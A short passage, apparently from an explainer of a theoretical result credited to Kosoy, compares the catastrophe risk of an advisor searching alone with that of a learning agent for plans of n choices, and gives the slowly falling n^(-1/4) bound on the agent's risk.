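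With n = 100, the advisor's search would take about 2^100 steps, and the disaster would almost certainly happen first. Building the right plan directly takes 100 steps, with a risk of about one in 100 million. Kosoy proves that as n grows, the agent's risk approaches zero, while the advisor's risk when working alone approaches 100%. The proven bound on the agent's risk falls slowly. Ignoring constants, it is n^(−1/4), which is 32% for n = 100 and reaches 1% only when the plan has 100 million choices.
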